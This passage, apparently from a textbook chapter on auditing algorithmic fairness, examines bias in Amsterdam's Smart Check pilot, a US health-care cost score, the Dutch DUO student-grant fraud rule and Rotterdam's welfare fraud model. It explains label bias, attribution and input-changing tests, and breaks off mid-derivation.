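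The reversal of the gaps is harder to explain. A low threshold would produce too many wrong flags, but it doesn't explain why they fell more heavily on women and Dutch applicants. The reweighting may have overcorrected. The team had fitted the weights to people who had already drawn an investigator's attention, and the relation between nationality and the label may well differ among ordinary applicants. That might explain the reversal by nationality, but less easily the one by sex, which the weights did not target. Chance is another possible explanation. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, a ratio of 1.22. Even if the model treated the sexes alike, a difference at least that large would appear in about one pilot in thirteen. The shifts also depend partly on who judged the cases, since "wrongly flagged" means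 that an investigator disagreed with the model, and the city had conceded that such judgments were subjective.

The audit is inconclusive, partly because Lighthouse Reports never saw individual records. European data protection law barred the city from sharing them, so Lighthouse Reports sent its code to city officials, who ran it and returned totals. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports says it knows of no earlier arrangement of this kind. The totals covered sex, three age cutoffs, Dutch and Western citizenship, and full-time and part-time parenthood, each taken separately, so they cannot show how migrant women fared, which was de Zwart's worry, or which of the 15 features caused a gap. The auditors also had to trust the city's numbers, though they saw no sign of tampering. More troublingly, when the city re-ran its own analysis, it could not reproduce its original split between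 training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall picture was the same.

The team wanted about another year to refine the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later told the council that it would have been very difficult to justify a pilot in which the algorithm showed "enormous bias". The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

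The city returned applications to the caseworkers, whose errors, according to its analysis, had fallen more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found this part of the decision difficult because returning to the old process was also a choice, with known biases. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council had never disputed that the old process discriminated, but wanted the city to focus on the cost of living and the distrust recipients face. Amsterdam has promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but, according to the Pulitzer Center, has postponed it several times.

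## A US health-care risk score biased by what it was trained to predict

A widely used American health-care score was trained on medical costs taken from insurance claims, whereas Amsterdam's labels were investigators' opinions, which could be wrong. The score predicted costs well but was still biased against Black patients, because hospitals used it to find people who were ill and its developer had trained it to find people who would be expensive. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) could show how this happened because they had data that outside researchers rarely get: the score's inputs, its outputs, its label and the patients' medical records.

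### What the score was for

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to decide whom to enroll. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified the tool in the study as Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth Group sells through its subsidiary Optum.

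The software used a year of insurance claims data for each patient, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race. It was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the program. A score above the 55th percentile sent the patient's file to a primary care doctor, who considered whether the program would help.

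### Sicker at the same score

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. This is the calibration test from the COMPAS dispute, applied to a quantity such as the average number of active chronic conditions instead of a yes-or-no outcome.

The score failed this test. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. The diabetes result is weaker evidence by itself because it is based on HbA1c, which varies with ethnicity, but the other four measures show the same pattern.

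To show how the gap affected places on the program, the researchers simulated selection without the gap. They repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient above the 97th percentile with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically identified for the program rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An auditor who looked only at flag rates would have missed the problem. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so about 4.5% of Black patients were flagged, compared with 2.8% of White patients. Demographic parity fails in Black patients' favour. But Black patients were also much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for White patients, and the difference in flag rates was too small to reflect that.

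### How an accurate prediction of cost understates need

*Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (Autor, 2025) presents the case to MIT economics students as a puzzle. The software does not use race, gives identical scores to patients with identical histories, and is calibrated. Autor's hint is to ask what outcome the score predicts.

The score was calibrated for cost, and by this standard it did not favour White patients anywhere in its range. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

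The bias arises because the relation between cost and illness differs by race. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. When the researchers also held the specific illnesses constant, the difference was still $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

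A simplified example shows how this produces the gap in health. Suppose each chronic condition costs $3,000 a year to treat, but each Black patient receives $1,800 less care a year than a White patient with the same conditions. A White patient with four conditions costs $12,000 and a Black patient with four costs $10,200, so a model that predicts both amounts perfectly ranks the White patient higher. A Black patient would need 4.6 conditions to reach a predicted cost of $12,000. In general, if treating H conditions costs kH for White patients and kH − d for Black patients, Black patients have d/k more conditions than White patients with the same predicted cost.

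Better training would not close this gap, because the model in the example already makes no errors. The gap can arise even when race is not an input, because the inputs include last year's costs and procedures, which already reflect the lower spending.

The study could not establish why spending was lower, but it reviews several likely reasons. Poor patients with insurance may still lack transport, time off work or child care. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and many Black patients have less trust in the health system. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, attribute the lower spending to systemic racism that made treatment harder to get.

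### The same model with other labels

To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues used the same method to train three new models, each with a different label. One predicted total costs, another avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. None used race as an input. They trained the models on two-thirds of the data and, in the rest, examined the patients whose scores were at or above each model's 97th percentile.

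| Label | Share of all costs in this group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

On the first three measures, the models differ by at most 4.4 percentage points, and a developer could defend any of them as reasonably accurate. Yet the Black share of the group nearly doubles between the first model and the last. Since the training method stayed the same, the label accounts for the change. The experiment also gives context for the earlier figure of 46.5%, which came from a simulation that used patients' recorded illnesses. No model can predict those perfectly, so the figure measures the size of the gap, not what a new label would achieve.

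Doctors helped decide who entered the program, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Their share would have been 18.3% if patients had been chosen at random within each percentile of the score, at the hospital's actual enrollment rates, and 29.2% if those with the worst predicted health had been chosen.

### The developer's response

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the developer, which repeated the work on its own national data from 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Obermeyer's team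 continued to work with the company without pay, hoping to build better labels into a future version.

Optum publicly called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" and said that the cost model was only one of many elements in selecting patients, the most important being the doctor's expertise (Ledford, 2019, *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms*). According to Massive Science's *Is artificial intelligence worsening COVID-19's toll on Black Americans?*, the company later said that the study had "grossly mischaracterized" a cost predictor based on one health system's incorrect use of it. New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it.

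Optum was right that the score was not biased as a predictor of cost, and Obermeyer agreed. But that answers the criticism only if the score is used to forecast spending, and Obermeyer replied that everyone knew the tool predicted cost yet used it to predict risk. His reply has some support from beyond the one hospital. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it also judged their accuracy by cost. The appeal to doctors' expertise is weaker, because their decisions did little to change the racial make-up of the program.

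### Why tracing the score to its inputs would miss the error

Attribution means dividing a prediction, or a gap between groups, into amounts assigned to input features. For this score, it might assign $4,000 of a patient's predicted cost to last year's hospital stay and $1,500 to a diagnosis of diabetes. Both amounts could correctly describe how the model reached its prediction. But the calculation uses only the model and its inputs, so every attribution would stay the same even if Black patients were far sicker than their insurance claims suggested.

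Attributing the gap between the groups' average scores to input features could be misleading. The average score was at the 52nd percentile for Black patients and the 50th for White patients, so the method would explain why Black patients scored slightly higher, when the complaint is that they did not score high enough. A good predictor of future spending should use past spending, so a large contribution from past spending would look wrong only to an analyst who already doubted that spending was the right target.

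An auditor can reveal the error by comparing the label with a better measure of what the user wants. Among patients with the same score, the auditor compares demographic groups on a second outcome not used in training. Here, groups with the same score have similar costs but differ in health. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) includes a question for developers about whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

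The second outcome, a count of diagnosed conditions, can also be flawed, because a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* warns that proxy outcomes may capture access to care instead of the burden of disease. Here, that flaw would probably strengthen the finding, because if Black patients' illnesses went undiagnosed more often, the true gap in health was larger than the study measured.

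Ordinary validation doesn't include this check. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional evaluation would have cleared the model, since cost is a reliable and well-measured quantity. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a formal test for models that predict the wrong thing. The auditor names one or more acceptable yes-or-no outcomes, Y₁ to Yₘ, and an unacceptable one, Ỹ, then recalibrates the score for each and compares the average losses. The model passes only if the data give good evidence that

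E[loss on Ỹ] > E[loss on Yⱼ] for every acceptable outcome Yⱼ,

where E means the average. In other words, the model must predict each acceptable outcome better than the unacceptable one. In an admissions example, Coston's test established this for gender but not for race. A failure to pass is inconclusive, because the test may miss a real difference.

The audit's result also depends on which outcome the auditor calls unacceptable. If the auditor chose race, the health-care score would probably pass, because Black and White patients had nearly the same average score. It would be more useful to test whether the score predicts high spending better than it predicts serious illness.

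### Later work on labels and inputs

Checking a label does not always require a large dataset. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) applied AEquity, a method based on how learnable each group's data are, to the same three candidate labels. A sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race and equal to 3% of the available data, was enough to detect the biased label and help choose a fairer one, though someone still has to propose the candidates.

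Sometimes cost is the only label available. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, examined whether choosing better inputs could help in that case. They trained two models to predict cost, using the data Obermeyer's team had released, which are synthetic records that imitate the real ones to protect patients' privacy. One model had 150 inputs, and the other had 128, leaving out past spending and demographic information. At every program size they tested, using the smaller model to select patients enrolled more Black patients and more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. Because the records are synthetic, the direction of the result is more informative than its exact size.

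Their explanation is a theorem about when extra information does harm. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the label, X the inputs already in the model and Z a candidate input. If the prediction is linear in Z, adding Z increases the mean squared error on the true outcome whenever

E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] and E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)] have opposite signs,

or the first is zero and Z changes the prediction. Cov, the covariance, is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Police data give the clearest illustration. Take two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest, but is also more likely to be arrested again. If neighbourhood itself has little effect on offending, adding it improves the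 prediction of arrests and worsens the prediction of crime.

The theorem makes attribution useful once an auditor has found that the label is wrong, because attribution can show which doubtful inputs the score depends on most. It can't show which of them to drop, because that depends on how Z relates to the true outcome. That relation is usually unobserved, so the developer has to measure the true outcome in a smaller sample or make assumptions about it.

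Replacing a financial label with a medical one does not always remove the problem. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2025) treat label bias as separate from unequal decision rates and unequal error rates, and find a possible case of it in lung cancer screening. Some screening models predict whether a person will develop cancer, and others predict how many years of life a scan would add. Black Americans have a lower average life expectancy, which researchers attribute to social conditions such as income and geography. A model trained on years gained could therefore rank a Black smoker below a White smoker with the same cancer risk because the Black smoker is expected to live fewer years.

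## Dutch student-grant checks and three neutral features

From 2012 to 2023 the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, scored students on how likely they were to be claiming a grant they had no right to. The score used type of education, age and distance to the parents' address. Origin was not an input, yet in 2014 students with a non-European migration background were twice as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk score. People wrote the scoring rule by hand, whereas Amsterdam's Smart Check and the American health-care score were learned models. The full table is public, so readers can see how the score depends on its inputs without having to estimate it.

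### How DUO scored students

Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive about €200 a month more than students who live at home. DUO, the agency that pays the grants, sent inspectors to check that students registered as living away from home lived at their registered address. According to DutchNews.nl (2024), officials visited almost 27,000 students between 2012 and 2023 and accused almost 10,000 of fraud. DUO drew on its investigators' "experience" to choose the risk indicators.

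Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the rule in full:

score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃)

R₁ is a factor for education. It is 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education (MBO 1–2), 1.1 for the two higher levels (MBO 3–4), 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. R₂ is a number of points, from 5 to 120, for the combination of age and distance. Younger students and those living closer to their parents generally get more. R₃ adds up to 30 points for some older students, depending on how old they were when they registered at an address of their own. A score of 60 or more meant high risk. These are the scores for students aged 21 or 22 with no adjustment:

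| Distance to parents | Points (R₂) | Score in MBO 1–2 | Score at university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 km | 85 | 102 | 68 |
| 2–5 km | 65 | 78 | 52 |
| 10–20 km | 30 | 36 | 24 |
| 50–500 km | 15 | 18 | 12 |

One can trace a score to an input by changing that input and looking up the new score in the table. A 21-year-old university student who lives 3 km from her parents scores 52. If she were in MBO 1–2 instead, she would score 78, which is high risk. If she were in MBO 1–2 and lived 15 km away, she would score 36.

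A DUO employee went through each region's list in order of score and picked students by hand, so the score alone did not decide who got a visit.

### Where the gap arose

DUO kept no record of students' origin, so journalists who investigated the checks in 2023 had to rely on surnames and estimates. In May 2024 Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied group totals for 298,882 grant recipients (248,649 from 2014 and 50,233 from 2019). The non-profit Algorithm Audit analysed the totals for DUO. A student counted as having a non-European migration background if the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe.

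Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) shows that in 2014 this group made up 22% of grant recipients but 36% of the 42,800 students with a high-risk score. About 28% of the group therefore had a high-risk score, compared with about 14% of students of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit calls it a bias when the make-up of a selected group differs from that of all grant recipients, though strictly this is a difference in proportions.

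Education and distance produced the gap. In MBO 1–2, the education level with the highest factor, 63.3% of students had a non-European background, compared with 13.2% at university. The share was 42.1% among students living up to a kilometre from their parents and 11.1% among those more than 50 km away. Age narrowed the gap, because students with a non-European background were more often over 25 and the rule gave older students fewer points, but it did not cancel the effect of the other two features.

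Missing data hid the gap in 2019, when students with a non-European background were only 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to have a high-risk score. A student whose parents' address was unknown got a score of zero and went into a separate "unknown" category, which often happened to migrants born outside Europe, including refugees. When the shares are recalculated from the published totals without this category, about 48% of the students with a non-European background had a high-risk score, compared with 34% of everyone else.

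The manual step added more to the gap than the score did. In 2014 DUO's staff picked about 1% of all recipients for a check, and students with a non-European background were 6.2 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be among them. Within the high-risk group they were still 5.5 times as likely. Suppose staff had instead picked at random within the high-risk, lower-risk and unknown groups, taking as many students from each as they really did. On the published totals, students with a non-European background would have had about 1.7 times everyone else's chance of a check. Even if staff had drawn everyone at random from the very highest risk category, where 43.5% had a non-European background, the ratio would have been about 2.7. (The published counts of selected students conflict, at 2,810 in one place and 3,180 in another, but the actual ratio is about 6 with either.)

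Staff followed instructions that also contained proxies. They skipped student houses, where students with a migration background were less likely to live, according to NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024). They also looked at how many people shared the floor space and whether the student was living with relatives, although the law entitles students who live with a brother or an aunt to the larger grant. Staff considered distance to the parents again, so it counted twice. Algorithm Audit saw no sign of prejudice in individual officials, but it did not investigate what caused the gap in this step.

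One set of figures seems to support DUO. In 2014, inspectors found a breach in about 60% of the visited students with a non-European background and about 17% of the other students they visited. Checking a group more often explains why it has more recorded breaches, but not why a larger share of the checks find one. Judged by the false discovery rate, which also favoured one side in the Amsterdam case, DUO was if anything too lenient with the group it visited most.

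That conclusion depends on the findings being right, and there are reasons to doubt them. DUO sometimes imposed fines based on conversations with neighbours, and Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reported that students won one in four of the court cases. Staff may also have picked the two groups on different grounds. A random sample would show how often each group misused the grant, but DUO's samples from 2014 and 2017 were too small. The burden on students who had done nothing wrong, in the inspectors' own judgment, was clearly unequal, since students with a non-European background were three times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be visited and cleared.

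### Exact attribution in an additive score

For a score that adds up its features, attribution is simple arithmetic. If the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where each w is a weight and each x a feature, the gap between the average scores of groups A and B is

gap = w₁ × (mean of x₁ in A − mean of x₁ in B) + w₂ × (mean of x₂ in A − mean of x₂ in B) + …

A feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between its means in the two groups. In an invented example, a score gives 2 points for one feature and 1 point for another. The first feature applies to 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and the second applies to 50% of group A and 30% of group B.

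- First feature: 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4
- Second feature: 1 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.2

The gap is 0.6, which matches the average scores of 1.7 and 1.1. Dividing the gap among the features is exact even if they are correlated, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. A feature with a large weight contributes nothing if it is equally common in both groups. A contribution can also be negative, as it would be for a feature like age at DUO.

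DUO's rule multiplies a student's points for age and distance by an education factor, so the score is not additive and the effect of education depends on those points. Moving a student from university to MBO 1–2 adds 40 points if she has 100 points for age and distance, but only 4 if she has 10.

Because the education factor multiplies the points for age and distance, how much of a gap is attributed to each depends on which is changed first. In another invented example, everyone in group A has a factor of 1.1 and 60 points, and everyone in group B has 0.9 and 40 points. The scores are 66 and 36, a gap of 30. Starting from group B, changing the factor first adds 0.2 × 40 = 8, and then changing the points adds 1.1 × 20 = 22. In the opposite order, the points add 0.9 × 20 = 18 and the factor adds 0.2 × 60 = 12. Both splits are correct. Averaging over the two orders, which is the idea behind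 the Shapley value, gives 10 for education and 20 for age and distance.

The threshold also complicates the analysis, because ten extra points don't change the classification of a student who scores 20 but make a student who scores 55 high risk. Splitting the average score among the features therefore doesn't show how much each one contributes to the high-risk rate, which is what Algorithm Audit measured. Since the rule is known, an analyst can still get exact answers by, for example, setting every student's education factor to 1.0 and counting the high-risk students again. Algorithm Audit reported whether each feature widened or narrowed the gap, but not by how much.

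### Direct effects, indirect effects and differences in spread

An additive score may also use the protected attribute itself, and two groups with the same average score can still have very different distributions of scores. Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025) cover both cases in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*. They require every group to have the same distribution of scores, which is stricter than requiring equal averages. They call a model's distance from this requirement "unfairness", although it measures only a gap between distributions.

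Let A be the protected attribute, coded 0 or 1, and γ its weight in the score. Let m be a group's average number of points from all the other features, and σ the standard deviation of the scores within a group, which measures how spread out they are. Then

unfairness = γ²Var(A) + Var(m) + 2γCov(A, m) + Var(σ).

Var and Cov are the variance and covariance across groups, weighted by group size. With two groups of equal size, the variance of a group quantity is the square of half the difference between the groups. The formula is exact when scores within each group follow a normal distribution.

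- The direct effect, γ²Var(A), comes from the protected attribute's own weight. It is zero for DUO's rule, which did not use origin.
- The indirect effect through feature means, Var(m), arises because the groups differ in their other features. In the first invented example the groups differ by 0.6 points, so this term is 0.3² = 0.09.
- The interaction, 2γCov(A, m), is positive if the direct and indirect effects favour the same group and negative if they oppose each other. If the score also gave group A 0.3 extra points, the direct effect would be 0.0225 and the interaction 0.09. If the score took 0.6 points away from group A, the interaction would be −0.18 and would exactly cancel the other two terms.
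- The difference in spread, Var(σ), remains even when the averages are equal. Suppose two groups both average 50 points, with standard deviations of 5 and 10. A cutoff at 60 would flag about 2% of the first group and 16% of the second.

Correlation between features made no difference to the division of the average gap, but it matters in two places here, the first of which is the indirect effect. In the invented example, 0.04 of the 0.09 comes from the first feature alone and 0.01 from the second. The remaining 0.04, almost half of the total, is a cross-term, which exists because both features are more common in the same group. Tierny and colleagues offer a simpler breakdown by feature that omits cross-terms, arguing that they are often small. That is doubtful when there are only two groups, since any two features whose means differ between the groups produce a cross-term.

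Groups can also differ in the spread of their scores. The variance of the invented score within a group is 4Var(x₁) + Var(x₂) + 4Cov(x₁, x₂). If people in one group who have one feature also tend to have the other, that group's scores are more spread out, and more of them are far above the average. An auditor who looked at one feature at a time would miss this.

Tierny and colleagues also tested what happens when a model leaves out the protected attribute. They measured the largest difference between the groups' cumulative score distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a model that predicted law students' grades, leaving out race cut the difference from 0.43 to 0.13. For one that predicted violent crime in US communities, the difference fell only from 0.61 to 0.55, because most of the protected attribute's effect was indirect. Their own correction, which rescales the scores separately for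 each group, reduced the crime model's difference to 0.12 but made its predictions somewhat less accurate. To use this correction, DUO would have had to know every student's origin and score students differently because of it.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in European law

European law also uses "direct" and "indirect" in a related sense. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without justification, even if no one intended it. Holstege and colleagues give the example of a Spanish pension scheme that treated part-time workers worse. More than 80% of part-time workers in Spain were women, and the Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2012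 that this was indirect discrimination.

An organisation can justify an indirect disadvantage only by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim and that its means are appropriate and necessary. This general defence is not available for direct discrimination based on race or ethnic origin, which the law allows only in narrow exceptions.

DUO had a legitimate aim, since some students did claim money they were not entitled to, but its risk score was much harder to justify. Such a score is appropriate only if its features are related to misuse, and a spokesperson for the education minister told NL Times that the government had never provided solid reasons for the criteria. DUO had rated vocational students as riskier because it thought they had less need to leave home. The Dutch data protection authority also found no objective justification, according to Privacy-Web's *DUO discrimineerde met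 risicoscore fraudeaanpak*. Even a score that predicted misuse would have had to be necessary, and DUO could have selected students for checks at random, as it began to do after the journalists published their findings.

Attribution helps with only part of this test. It can show that a neutral feature disadvantages a group and by how much, but not whether the feature is a good reason to treat people differently. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) also objects that the profiling discriminated by socio-economic status, which a comparison by origin would not reveal.

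On 1 March 2024, the government apologised for indirect discrimination. It later set aside €61 million to repay about 10,000 people for fines and for grants they had to return, as reported in Erasmus Magazine's *10,000 students to receive compensation after discriminatory fraud checks*. In 2026 it added €80 million for payments of up to €2,000 each, according to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*.

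In June 2026 a state commission on discrimination and racism advised the government to stop all data-driven profiling and check people at random or check everyone. It found that DUO had not looked hard enough for alternatives to the algorithm. DUO is nevertheless building a new detection system, and the minister has promised an independent review before it is used, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. If misuse is rare, most random visits will go to students who have done nothing wrong, a drawback the commission plays down in its advice. But random checks spread those visits evenly and would produce the unbiased estimate of misuse that DUO never had.

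### Detecting bias without data on origin

Testing decisions for ethnic bias requires data on people's ethnicity, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of such "special categories" of data. These also include religion and health, but not age or gender. An auditor can therefore usually compare women with men more easily than one ethnic group with another.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains an exception that allows the use of sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Holstege and colleagues warned that its relation to the GDPR was uncertain. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, so an organisation that wants to use the exception in late 2026 has to check the conditions in the amended text. The exception might not have helped DUO anyway, because the Act's definition of an AI system is not meant to cover programs that only carry out rules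 written by people.

DUO solved this problem with help from Statistics Netherlands, which already held the data on students' origins. The office calculated the make-up of 1,401 groups of students, rounded the counts to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups smaller than ten, so DUO never learned any individual's origin. Few private companies can rely on a national statistics office for this kind of help.

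Holstege and colleagues therefore tested a tool that looks for affected groups without such data. It adapts a method by Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya called hierarchical bias-aware clustering. The user supplies the records, the decisions and a "bias metric", which in this case was whether a student had a high-risk score. The tool then works as follows:

1. It sets aside 20% of the records for a later test and puts the rest in one cluster.
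2. It picks the cluster in which the metric varies most and splits it in two, placing together students who share the most categories of education, age and distance.
3. It keeps the split if both new clusters are large enough and at least one has an average on the metric no lower than the old cluster's.
4. It repeats this with clusters it has not yet tried, until it can make no more useful splits.
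5. It assigns the records it set aside to the nearest cluster and tests whether each cluster's high-risk rate differs from everyone else's, with a stricter standard of proof because it runs several tests.

For 2014, leaving out students with an unknown risk, the tool found three clusters.

| Cluster | Students | High risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
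| Mainly higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More often vocational and close to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

Holstege and colleagues estimated the last column after the search, using Statistics Netherlands totals for each combination of education, age and distance, to check whether the tool had found the right students. The cluster with the most high-risk scores had the largest share of students with a non-European background, and the 2019 data gave a similar result.

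This success is weaker than it looks because the tool searched for groups using the same three features that determine the score, so it was almost bound to find that students with high-scoring features had high scores. Anyone could have learned this from DUO's table. Holstege and colleagues ran into a version of this problem in simulations, where an ordinary statistical test often showed differences in predictions between clusters even though the true outcome was equally common in all of them. For such cases they propose a test that compares the result with those obtained when the true outcomes are shuffled at random, but DUO had true outcomes for only 3,179 students. The tool is more useful for a model whose workings are secret or too complicated to read.

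The clusters also depend on the settings. In an earlier run on the same students, Algorithm Audit required at least 25,000 students per cluster, and the most affected cluster contained only MBO 3–4 students. That cluster left out MBO 1–2, where the education factor was highest and most students had a non-European background.

Without the figures on origin, an auditor would have had only a description of vocational students living near their parents, and would have had to guess which protected group, if any, it matched. Holstege and colleagues therefore present the tool as a starting point for human experts, who must judge whether a difference amounts to discrimination. The search also could not have found the larger part of the gap at DUO, which arose when staff picked students by hand, partly based on whether they lived in a student house or with relatives. The tool had no data on either.

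## Rotterdam's fraud model, tested one input at a time

The model Rotterdam used to look for welfare fraud passed 315 inputs through 500 decision trees, so nobody could look up the effect of changing an input in a short table, as they could with a student's type of education in DUO's scoring rule. But the city gave journalists a working copy of the model, so they could change an input for thousands of people and record how the scores changed.

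### The model and the files

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. From 2017 the city scored each of them between 0 and 1 with a fraud model built with the consultancy Accenture, and officials referred the top tenth for investigation. They investigated about 1,000 people in an average year and could skip people they had checked recently. Some investigations involved only documents such as bank statements. WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) describes another in which inspectors went through a mother's laundry and counted the toothbrushes. An official review later upheld her complaint.

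The inputs included age, sex, district, number of children, the length of the person's last relationship and how often they had emailed the city. Another 54 inputs recorded caseworkers' opinions, such as whether someone was good at persuading others. Where caseworkers could write a comment, the model received a 1 for any comment and a 0 for a blank, so praise and criticism had the same effect.

The model learned from the records of 12,707 people the city had already investigated. The label showed whether the investigator had found a breach of the rules, but did not distinguish deliberate fraud from an honest mistake on a form.

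A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. *Rotterdam Risk Scores*, an online reconstruction that runs the real model, displays one in which a person had a first child before the age of 17.5, has lived at the same address for less than 4,550 days and has fewer than 4.5 appointment reports of a certain kind. This path ends in 0.0066. Training adds the trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones leave. For a person with inputs x,

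score = s(t₁(x) + t₂(x) + … + t₅₀₀(x)),

where t₁(x) is the number from the first tree, and s rescales the total to lie between 0 and 1.

In a decision tree, each answer determines which question comes next, so the effect of one input depends on the others. For example, the next question in a tree might be about language for men and about children for women. Because no input has a fixed weight, the score can't be divided among the inputs with the simple arithmetic that works for an additive score.

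Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) recounts how the newsroom made more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries. Rotterdam was the only city willing to share its code. It also released the list of inputs, its own evaluations and, when legal action seemed possible, the model file. It refused to release the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts of each input instead. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*, the source code of those charts accidentally contained the individual records, without names, postcodes or labels.

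The city's evaluation found the model 50% better at predicting fraud than random selection, but Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the accuracy curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing". When the city investigated people at random, it found breaches in about 21% of cases. If "50% better" refers to this rate, about 32% of the people the model flagged had broken a rule. That is better than chance, but more than two-thirds of the investigations would still have found nothing.

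### Two tests for two kinds of dependence

Lighthouse Reports ran a group comparison and an input-changing test for each input. For the group comparison, the team scored the real records, counted the highest tenth of scores as high risk, and calculated the share of each group above that threshold. A group with 13% of its members above the threshold, compared with 10% overall, is over-represented by a factor of 1.3. This comparison checks demographic parity. It measures statistical dependence, meaning that the distribution of scores differs between groups, whether or not the model uses group membership as an input.

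The input-changing test works as follows, with sex as the example:

1. Make two copies of all the records.
2. Record everyone in one copy as a man and everyone in the other as a woman, leaving the other inputs as they are.
3. Run the model on both copies, so that each person gets two scores.
4. Compare each person's two scores, and compare the share of each copy above the high-risk threshold.

Any difference must come from the recorded sex, because nothing else has changed. The test measures functional dependence, meaning that the output changes when one input changes and all the others stay fixed. Lighthouse Reports calls the corresponding criterion controlled statistical parity:

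P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, C = c) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, C = c),

where Ŷ = 1 means a high-risk score and C stands for the person's other characteristics. Read literally, this compares women with men who are identical in every other respect. With 315 inputs, 12,707 records would contain hardly any such pairs, and the copies supply the missing partner for everyone.

Either kind of dependence can exist without the other. DUO's score depended statistically on origin but not functionally, because origin was not an input. A score can also depend functionally on gender while men and women have the same average. This would happen if a score added 2 points for being a woman and 10 points for not having passed a Dutch test, and 50% of men and 30% of women had not passed. Men would average 5 points and women would average 2 + 3 = 5, yet every woman would score 2 points less if the city had recorded her as a man.

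The two measurements are linked. Write f(woman, C) for the score of a person with other inputs C who is recorded as a woman, and f(man, C) for the same person recorded as a man. The gap between the average scores of women and men is then the sum of two amounts:

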